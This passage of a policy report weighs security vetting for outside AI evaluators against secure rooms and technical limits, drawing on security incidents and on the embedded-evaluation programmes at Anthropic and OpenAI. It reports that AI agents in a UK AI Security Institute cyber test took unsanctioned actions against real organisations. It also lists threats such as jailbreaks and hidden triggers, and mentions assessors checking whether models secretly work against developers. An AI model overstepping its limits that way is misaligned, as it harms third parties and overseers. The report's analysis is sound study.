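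The oversight board has since closed. In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported the government's explanation that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The company that holds the centre was still active and filed a routine statement in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page based on company filings. The filing doesn't show how many evaluations the company still does, and without the annual reports, the public has no recent evidence of its independence.

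The British government wants broader powers to exclude suppliers. In August, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported on proposals that would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier, without publicly naming the supplier.

### Commercial testing laboratories

Makers of security products routinely show their designs to private laboratories for testing. Two of the main testing systems are FIPS 140, a US government standard for encryption hardware and software, and Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating many kinds of security product. US agencies must use products validated under FIPS 140 to encrypt sensitive unclassified information, so companies that want to sell to them have good reason to pay for testing.

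Laboratory accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to carry out particular tests, and is different from the accreditation of a secure room. In the United States, a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, accredits laboratories. The handbook *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the requirements for FIPS 140 laboratories.

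A separate handbook covers Common Criteria. Laboratories must describe their premises, staff, equipment and planned tests when they apply, according to *Understanding NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* by Lazarus Alliance, a compliance company. ISO/IEC 17025, the underlying international standard for testing laboratories, also requires them to be impartial and to make legally enforceable promises to keep clients' information confidential.

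A FIPS 140 review works roughly like this:

1. The maker chooses an accredited laboratory, pays it and signs a contract that covers confidentiality.
2. It gives the laboratory the product, its design documents and, where relevant, its source code.
3. The laboratory checks these against published requirements, such as whether the product can erase its secret keys.
4. The laboratory sends its results to a validation programme run jointly by the US and Canadian governments.
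5. If the programme is satisfied, it publishes a certificate and a description of the product's security rules, but not the confidential design.

The testers generally need no clearances, because the design is a trade secret rather than classified information. The laboratory decides which employees to trust with it, within the terms of its accreditation and contract. A non-citizen could do the work if export controls and the contract allowed it.

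The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Government officials counter this by checking its results, and a laboratory that did poor work could lose its accreditation. A laboratory also cannot test a product that it helped to design. These rules do not make the laboratory financially independent of the maker.

Companies keep giving their designs to laboratories that also test competitors' products. This suggests that they find the contracts and accreditation good enough, although those that want to sell to governments may have little choice. The laboratories' controls also delay each client less than a clearance would, because the laboratory is already accredited when the client arrives. The main limitation is that laboratories largely test against requirements written in advance, so they may miss problems nobody anticipated.

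### Which case AI evaluation resembles most

The table compares the four cases.

| | NASA | Air Force nuclear software | Huawei centre | Commercial laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the vetting** | US government | The Safety Center approves the organisation; other agencies clear its people | UK government for staff; both sides for the building | An accreditation body for the laboratory; the laboratory for its staff |
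| **What they vet** | Background and export eligibility; clearances where needed | Independence, plus clearances for classified material | Staff loyalty and reliability; security of the building | Competence, impartiality and confidentiality |
| **Where the work happens** | Largely NASA premises | The reviewers' own or shared facilities | A secure building owned by Huawei | Usually the laboratory |
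| **Who pays** | NASA | US government | Huawei | The product's maker |
| **What they have found** | Few public details | No public results | Hundreds of vulnerabilities and poor engineering | Certificates for products that pass |
| **Main cost of the controls** | Some foreign experts cannot take part | Duplicated work and less informative fault reports | Long waits and lost recruits | Preparation before accreditation |

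The Huawei centre is the closest match for a deep evaluation of an AI model. A private company let a small group of specialists study its valuable code in a controlled building. The specialists needed enough access to find problems that the company had missed or hidden, and the government and the public needed to be able to trust the results. Embedded AI evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, face the same conflict between access and independence that Darroch described.

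The first difference between the Huawei centre and AI evaluation is who distrusts whom. Britain vetted the centre's staff mainly because it was worried about Huawei and British networks, whereas AI developers are worried about the evaluators. A government clearance might reassure developers a little, but it would not be designed around their commercial interests. Huawei protected its own commercial interests by employing the staff and approving the building.

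Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. An AI company in a voluntary evaluation has much less to lose by refusing a request or ending the arrangement.

The staff in Banbury also worked for one company and studied only its products, so they were unlikely to carry its secrets to a rival while employed there. An AI evaluator may have several competing developers as clients, which makes it more like a commercial laboratory. The laboratories' combination of advance approval, contracts and conflict-of-interest rules would therefore suit it better than Developed Vetting.

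But laboratory testing is a poor guide to the AI evaluation itself. Laboratories can check whether a product erases its keys because the standard defines what the product must do, while AI evaluators often look for dangerous abilities or behaviour that nobody has fully specified. AI evaluators also cannot read a model's weights the way Huawei's reviewers read source code, where they could point to the exact line that made a safe function unsafe.

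Stealing a model's weights could also do more damage than stealing Huawei's source code. A thief would still have needed suitable equipment to run Huawei's code and customers to buy it, but could run a stolen model on rented computers. AI developers therefore have good reason to keep the weights on their own machines, whatever clearances the evaluators hold.

AI evaluators have an easier job than the centre did in one way, because a model's weights do not need compiling. A developer could give the evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of the file under review, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone with access to the released model's file could then check whether it matched. The developer could still change the model's instructions or safety filters after the evaluation, so the evaluator would need a record of those as well.

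## What AI developers fear from evaluators and what vetting would prevent

Theft of the model weights is probably the worst harm an AI developer could suffer by letting evaluators in, but developers have other worries. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, ran a taskforce to map them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three online workshops in late 2025 and on separate consultations. Together these involved 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from leading AI companies.

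Google supported the project and has an interest in the answer, since Google decides how much of its models outsiders can see. The authors say the views are not necessarily Google's. A bigger weakness is the shortage of evidence. Companies rarely disclose incidents, and the authors acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, so the ratings are based partly on expert opinion.

### Seven threats and how access affects them

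The taskforce listed seven threats, plus weaponisation, which is harm that someone does with the model's abilities after obtaining them. It rated how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. The table gives its ratings for sending queries, reading a model's internals and altering them. A dash means no rating.

| Threat | What happens | Querying | Reading internals | Altering internals |
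|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger | – | – | High |
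| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An intruder gets hold of an evaluator's password or key | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended, and someone exploits it | Medium | – | High |
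| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause harm, such as a cyberattack | Medium | Medium | High |

"High" means that the access is a main route to the harm and that an attack would be much harder without it. It does not mean that the harm is likely or severe, so a developer can't add up the ratings to find out how dangerous an evaluator is.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because changes could affect everyone who later uses the model. This is true of the model the public uses, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers poses much less of this risk, as long as the developer deletes the copy at the end.

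Reading gets the higher rating for theft, but the taskforce's category covers reading both activations and weights, which are very different kinds of access. The hypothetical nonprofit evaluator could train a probe on activations without being able to download the weights. It might still reconstruct some of the model's parameters, as Charnock and colleagues warned, but that is a much harder way to steal a model than copying a file.

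Querying a model also carries some risk of theft. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its own models on large numbers of answers from OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Anyone with an account can try this on a public model, so vetting a few evaluators would hardly reduce the risk. Vetting matters more for an unreleased model, which few outsiders can query.

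The taskforce illustrated its categories with real incidents, most of which did not involve evaluators. The culprits included a Google employee, the makers of a criminal chatbot, and thieves who stole login tokens from a sales software company. Only one of the main examples, the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, began with outside researchers whom Meta had approved.

### Which thieves a developer is trying to stop

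RUSI's ratings compare kinds of access. An older scheme compares kinds of attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described 38 ways of attacking weights and defined five security levels. A developer at each level could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. organised cybercriminals and insiders
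4. routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies

RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level five, and that getting there would probably take help from governments.

The levels are useful here because vetting mainly defends against insiders, who first appear at level three. A developer at level two has more basic security problems to fix than disloyal evaluators. An evaluator can also lower a developer's level. If a developer protects its weights at level four but gives a copy to a nonprofit that can only keep out amateurs, thieves will target the nonprofit's copy.

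The scheme dates from before AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) could help hackers much. By May 2026 criminals were using agents to search automatically for weaknesses in one evaluator's systems, so small groups may now be able to do what RAND associated with larger ones.

### What has gone wrong so far

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers. Someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors and poor protection. Meta didn't intend the leak, but whoever uploaded the model may have leaked it deliberately.

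The evaluator METR, an American nonprofit, had two security incidents in the spring of 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A fault silently disabled the app's required Google login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days.

An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

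The theft went unnoticed for so long partly because METR's normal work looks a lot like abuse. Its evaluations require huge amounts of computing, so its staff were used to strange error messages and heavy traffic. The key had no spending limit, and since METR wasn't paying, nobody had a bill to check.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services and sent staff fake messages. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. The tool was meant to return only public data, but a bug also made unpublished results accessible. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly put some data from sensitive models in it.

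An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing. METR had taken it offline during the attack and put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug, and believes they took no sensitive information in either incident. This is METR's own account, but an outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft.

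Intruders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor in April, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a security vendor's summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the group used a contractor's compromised login and guessed the model's web address from material exposed in another company's data breach. The group reportedly used the model, which can find serious software flaws, to build simple websites. Anthropic said its core systems were not affected.

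The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had a different kind of accident in July, when AI agents it was testing on cybersecurity challenges targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters in such tests to find out the most they can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

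The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. All the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists several factors that AISI thought might have contributed, including that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. AISI stopped the tests and in October described changes to its security.

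Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet.

Developers have reason to dislike such accidents even when no secrets leak, because their model attacks a third party. RUSI's list doesn't really cover this. The taskforce concentrated on what people do with access and mostly left aside misbehaving models.

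### The engineer who stole from Google

An employee committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains its models.

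Within weeks of starting, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his home machine in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts, because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

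Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

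### Would vetting have prevented these cases?

The table compares vetting with a secure room and with technical limits. The secure room has no internet access, and people cannot bring devices in or take files out. Technical limits are restrictions built into the systems, such as blocked downloads or spending caps. The entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Case | Personnel vetting | Secure room | Technical limits |
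|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Perhaps, if it had put off the person who posted the model | Yes, if researchers could use the model only there | Yes, if Meta had kept the weights on its own servers |
| METR's stolen key, March 2026 | No. The researcher made a mistake | Yes, but a room is excessive for public models | Yes. A spending cap would have limited the loss, and a ban on personal servers could have prevented it |
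| Mythos break-in, April 2026 | Unlikely, if the intruders stole the login | Yes, if the model was available only there | Probably. A physical security key makes a stolen password much less useful |
| METR's exposed database, May 2026 | No. Nobody acted in bad faith | Yes, if sensitive results had stayed inside | Yes. Separate public and internal systems would have contained the bug |
| AISI's agents, July 2026 | No. The agents caused the trouble | Yes, but it would have prevented a test that needed the internet | Yes, if AISI had restricted which sites the agents could reach |
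| Google engineer, 2022–23 | A check at hiring would have come too early | Partly. He needed many of the documents for his job | Probably, if Google had blocked or spotted the uploads |

Personnel vetting would do little to prevent these cases, mainly because most of them began with a mistake or a stolen login. The clearest example is AISI, which is part of the British government, so its staff should have passed at least the ordinary government checks. Nobody suspects them of disloyalty, and training in how to set up a test safely would have been more useful than a deeper look at their finances.

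The Google case is the most favourable to vetting, but whether vetting would have helped depends on the kind. Ding's thefts began three years after Google hired him, so a one-off check at hiring would have found nothing. Continuous vetting, which watches for things like arrests and debts, might have missed them too. People with clearances also have to report foreign contacts and outside jobs. Ding would have had to declare the Chinese company or lie about it, and an investigator could have caught the lie.

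A US clearance requirement would certainly have stopped him, since he wasn't a US citizen. But it would also have kept every other foreign engineer off the project, which is a lot to give up to stop one thief. And it would have done nothing to stop a citizen who had the same idea.

The LLaMA leak is harder to judge because Hurel and colleagues do not identify who posted the model. A researcher who had signed a contract and passed a background check might have hesitated. But Meta was relying on everyone who had a copy to behave well, and one person was enough to make the weights permanently public.

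Six incidents are too few to show how often each kind of problem happens, and they are not a fair sample. Accidents are easier to discover than betrayals and less embarrassing to publish, and METR and AISI chose to disclose theirs. A spy who copied a model without being caught would not appear in the table.

### How much risk do a few evaluators add?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people inside an AI company can reach its secrets, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a serious loss, deliberately or by accident. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.999^200, or 81.9%, so the chance of at least one loss is 18.1%.

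The company now gives six evaluators the same access for a year. If they are as risky as its own staff, the chance of a loss rises to 18.6%. If vetting halves the risk from each evaluator, the chance of a loss rises to only 18.4%.

| Who has access | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| 200 insiders | 18.1% |
| 200 insiders and six evaluators | 18.6% |
| 200 insiders and six vetted evaluators | 18.4% |
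| 200 insiders and six evaluators, all vetted | 9.8% |
| 200 insiders, and six evaluators for eight weeks only | 18.2% |

So the evaluators add about half a percentage point, and vetting them removes about half of that. Vetting the company's own staff as well, with the same effect, would nearly halve the total. A developer worried about insiders should start with its own 200 staff. A company would look odd demanding government-style clearances from six outside evaluators when its own engineers had only an ordinary background check.

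If the invented nonprofit sent six people for its eight weeks and their risk were spread evenly over the year, they would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing half of that would not justify a few months of vetting.

The sums assume that the risks are independent, but real risks are often linked. If the six evaluators all use one badly protected server, a single break-in could expose everything that any of them can see. Treating them as six separate risks would then overstate the chance of a loss and understate its size. A foreign intelligence service that decided to target the company would also raise everyone's risk at the same time.

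The number of evaluators matters less than what they can take. The calculations count every loss as equal, but leaked weights may be a permanent loss, while a leaked test result is an embarrassment. If the six evaluators can only query the model and read activations on the developer's servers, they could still leak what they learn, but most of them would have no practical way to leak the weights, whether through carelessness or disloyalty.

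Suppose the developer instead sends a copy of the weights to the evaluators' employer, whose server has a 2% chance per year of being broken into. That server alone would raise the total from 18.1% to 19.8%, more than three times the increase from the six people in the original example. Vetting those six people would not make the server any safer. A developer worried about its weights therefore gains more from keeping them on its own systems than from vetting its evaluators.

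### The developers' best reply

Developers could fairly answer that averages hide the danger they care about most, which is that a state that wants a model could recruit someone with access to it. This may be rare, but it is hard to detect, and a developer could lose the advantage it has spent billions of dollars to build if it happened once. In RAND's terms, this is an attacker from level four or five working through an insider. We can learn very little about that danger from METR's stolen credits and AISI's runaway agents.

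Ding's case supports part of this argument. The judge called his thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet he uploaded files for about 11 months at one of the most technically capable companies in the world. A trained, state-backed agent would presumably do better. The sentence of less than a year is also a weak deterrent, so developers have good reason to prefer prevention to prosecution.

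However, the case doesn't show that a state recruited anyone. Prosecutors said that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but the judge found that they hadn't proved it. He looks more like an employee who wanted to get rich from his employer's work. There is no good public count of how often states have recruited people inside AI companies, so developers are asking others to rely partly on their word about this risk.

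Evaluators could also be more tempting targets than assumed above. A small nonprofit has less security than a large company and may have access to models from several of them. The hypothetical nonprofit's director abroad and foreign funder also give a foreign government more ways to apply pressure. If each of the six evaluators were ten times as risky as an employee, they would raise the chance of a loss from 18.1% to 22.9%. Vetting that halved their risk would bring it down to 20.6%, a considerably larger benefit than if they were only as risky as employees.

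Vetting seems unlikely to halve the risk from someone a state has recruited, though it could reduce it a little. It could screen out people who are easy to pressure, and a state might pass over a person who has to report foreign contacts. But a careful recruit with a clean record would probably pass. If recruitment is hard for a company to detect, it is also hard for an investigator to detect, and several people with US government clearances have gone on to leak secrets. The developers' argument supports limiting what any one person can take more than it supports relying on character checks.

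Technical limits such as blocking downloads can't stop an evaluator from remembering how a developer filters its training data, or which training approaches failed and which one worked, and telling a rival. The RUSI taskforce rated access to training data as a high risk for capability reconstruction. To protect information that people can remember, a developer has to rely on choosing trustworthy evaluators, telling them no more than they need to know and holding them to a contract.

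## How AI evaluators are screened and housed today

Developers already choose their evaluators, restrict what they see and bind them with contracts. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that they would bring evaluators into their offices. Under the terms known so far, these evaluators undergo private screening and use company equipment. Government clearances matter mainly for people who test models on a government's behalf.

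### METR's own rules

METR receives unreleased models and confidential information from several developers, so one careless employee could harm more than one company. METR runs background and reference checks when hiring, but most of its published policy, current as of February 2026, covers what staff may know and say after they join.

The policy sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers directly involved may know the most restricted information, which includes an unreleased model's abilities, the dates of its evaluation and the name of its developer. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

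METR also separates the projects on its computers. Each evaluation of an unreleased model gets its own secret copy of METR's testing code, and only the people assigned to that evaluation can query the model or read its answers. An intruder who took over the account of a researcher outside the evaluation should therefore find nothing about it. This is a private-sector version of need-to-know in which METR, rather than the company that owns the secret, decides day to day who gets access.

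New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. The policy warns them about leaks that are easy to overlook:

- A calendar entry can show a client's name on the screen outside a meeting room.
- An employee who confirms that METR does *not* have a certain model helps people guess which ones it does have.
- A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the person placing it knows.

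METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and encourages staff to report them. This may do more good than deeper background checks, since most known incidents involving evaluators began with mistakes.

METR allows only approved software on its computers, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. Staff log in with a method designed to stop attackers from using stolen passwords. A central system collects activity records and escalates any alert that stays open for 12 hours. METR also arranges security tests and audits at least once a year.

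These measures helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is an auditing standard for how organisations protect their clients' data. A Type I auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, which is stronger evidence. The difference matters here because the theft of METR's API key in March went through a researcher's personal server, where good controls on METR's own machines were little help.

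METR's premises are much less secure than a SCIF. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Sharing the space makes it harder to keep a client's identity secret, and METR's list of easy mistakes includes having sensitive conversations in rooms with poor soundproofing.

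### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The company announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to examine the unpublished material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing advanced models and to own no shares in the company they examine.

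Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Company equipment is more secure because the company can control what the machines store and where they send files, but it also means the evaluators work on machines owned by the company they are evaluating.

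METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

The first big test of these terms came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI does part of the research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the announcement. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly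 for analysing data.

METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and interviews. The assessment therefore gave METR much information about Anthropic but nothing close to access to the weights. Of the threats the RUSI taskforce listed, the relevant ones were accidental exposure and capability reconstruction, not model theft.

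Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Access to the confidential version of an Anthropic report let METR make a criticism that nobody could have made from the public version alone. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

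### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its broadest conclusions freely but complained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because rival developers could use them to speed up their own work.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some of the missing evidence clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted removed.

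Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

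McCandlish's defence is plausible but hard to test, because a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell whether Anthropic removed too much of it. It is also somewhat unclear how much Anthropic can redact. EconoTimes describes redaction categories set in advance, but according to METR's report, Anthropic has the right to redact *any* non-public information. The assessment began before the October announcement, which may explain the difference.

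Even Top Secret clearances for METR's staff would not have filled the gaps in the public report, because METR had already seen the evidence and Anthropic objected to showing it to everyone else. A better remedy would be to give the full version to a second group of independent experts, who could say whether they agree with METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a promise similar to Amodei's. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published seven principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

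The programme itself followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different job.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
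| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, should follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Goodfire's work sounds closest to white-box access, which no outside evaluator had yet piloted on a closed model as of January, according to Charnock and colleagues. But it is also the least like an independent review, so Goodfire may tell the public the least about the model even though it examines the model most deeply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire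 for more than $5 billion.

The programme's rules cover five matters that government vetting also deals with, though OpenAI handles them by contract.

OpenAI gives assessors what it thinks each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. This is OpenAI's form of need-to-know, and the company has the same conflict of interest that the missile developer had.

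Assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI, not on copies of its material at their own offices. OpenAI supplies at least Transluce with devices as well as desks. This protects the model much better than sending it to four small organisations, each with its own security system.

Apollo Research can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a safety monitor for two days. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

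A fair reason for such a rule is that an engineer can be wrong or know only part of the story. But the rule is most restrictive when the company kept no record, which is when an insider's word matters most. The right to report a refusal partly offsets this, because repeated refusals would look bad.

**Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.** A cooling-off period normally stops someone from moving straight from reviewing a company to working for it, or the reverse. The Air Force has a similar rule for its nuclear software reviewers. AI companies and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a long ban would limit the job options of an evaluator's staff more than it limits those of most weapons reviewers.

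OpenAI's rules include "responsible disclosure" periods, which delay publication. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw give the maker time to fix it before publishing. A delay makes sense for a working method of getting round a model's safety controls. It makes less sense for a finding that the company had no adequate safety controls, because publishing that would give attackers little help and might matter a great deal to the public.

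### The conditions Transluce accepted

The most detailed public account of the terms of evaluators' access is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can read the models' raw written reasoning, some of OpenAI's unpublished tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also run some of their own tools. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

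Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The published terms don't mention citizenship, a government clearance or a minimum period of residence. They also don't include criteria like those in the 13 adjudicative guidelines for US clearances, so an outsider can't tell what would disqualify someone.

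Private screening can be faster than government clearance. Transluce's access began about 12 weeks after Altman's pledge, including the time spent on negotiations, while contractors wait an average of 197 days, or about 28 weeks, for a Secret clearance.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The researchers can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. GAO's standards require similar disclosure from government auditors, and publishing the refusals gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause.

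Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. These options for raising a complaint go beyond what the US rules on classified visits offer, but everyone who hears the complaint belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

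The second restriction could hide the most important findings. If OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in a released model but missed half of it in a newer internal one, the public report could cover only the released model, and readers might conclude that the tests work well. The board's committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company would know, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

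The invented nonprofit evaluator would find these terms much easier to meet than a facility clearance. They would not automatically exclude its 12 non-citizens, and they describe screening the people who will work on site, not an organisation's directors and donors. Its director abroad and the foreign foundation that supplies 20% of its funds might never come up, unless OpenAI treated them as a conflict of interest. OpenAI would still have to approve each person, under criteria the evaluator might not know.

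### Objections from outside

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo is one of the assessors that can talk to OpenAI employees, but mainly to those OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought talking to employees was important because they point out what reviewers have missed.

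OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

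Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors were credible, but he argued that it did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to fuller access and not be a retreat from it.

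The complaint about Slack is harder to judge than the one about interviews. Access to everyone's messages would expose evaluators to a lot of information they don't need, including secrets they might later take to a competitor. But evaluators who see only what the company has selected can't easily discover what it left out. One compromise would be to let evaluators search messages about the systems they are evaluating, on OpenAI's machines and with a record of every search.

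Interviews are easier to defend. An employee who approaches an assessor is probably worried about something, and a rule that includes the employer in the conversation will discourage some of the people with the most to say. Employees could instead approach a contact at the board's committee, outside the management chain.

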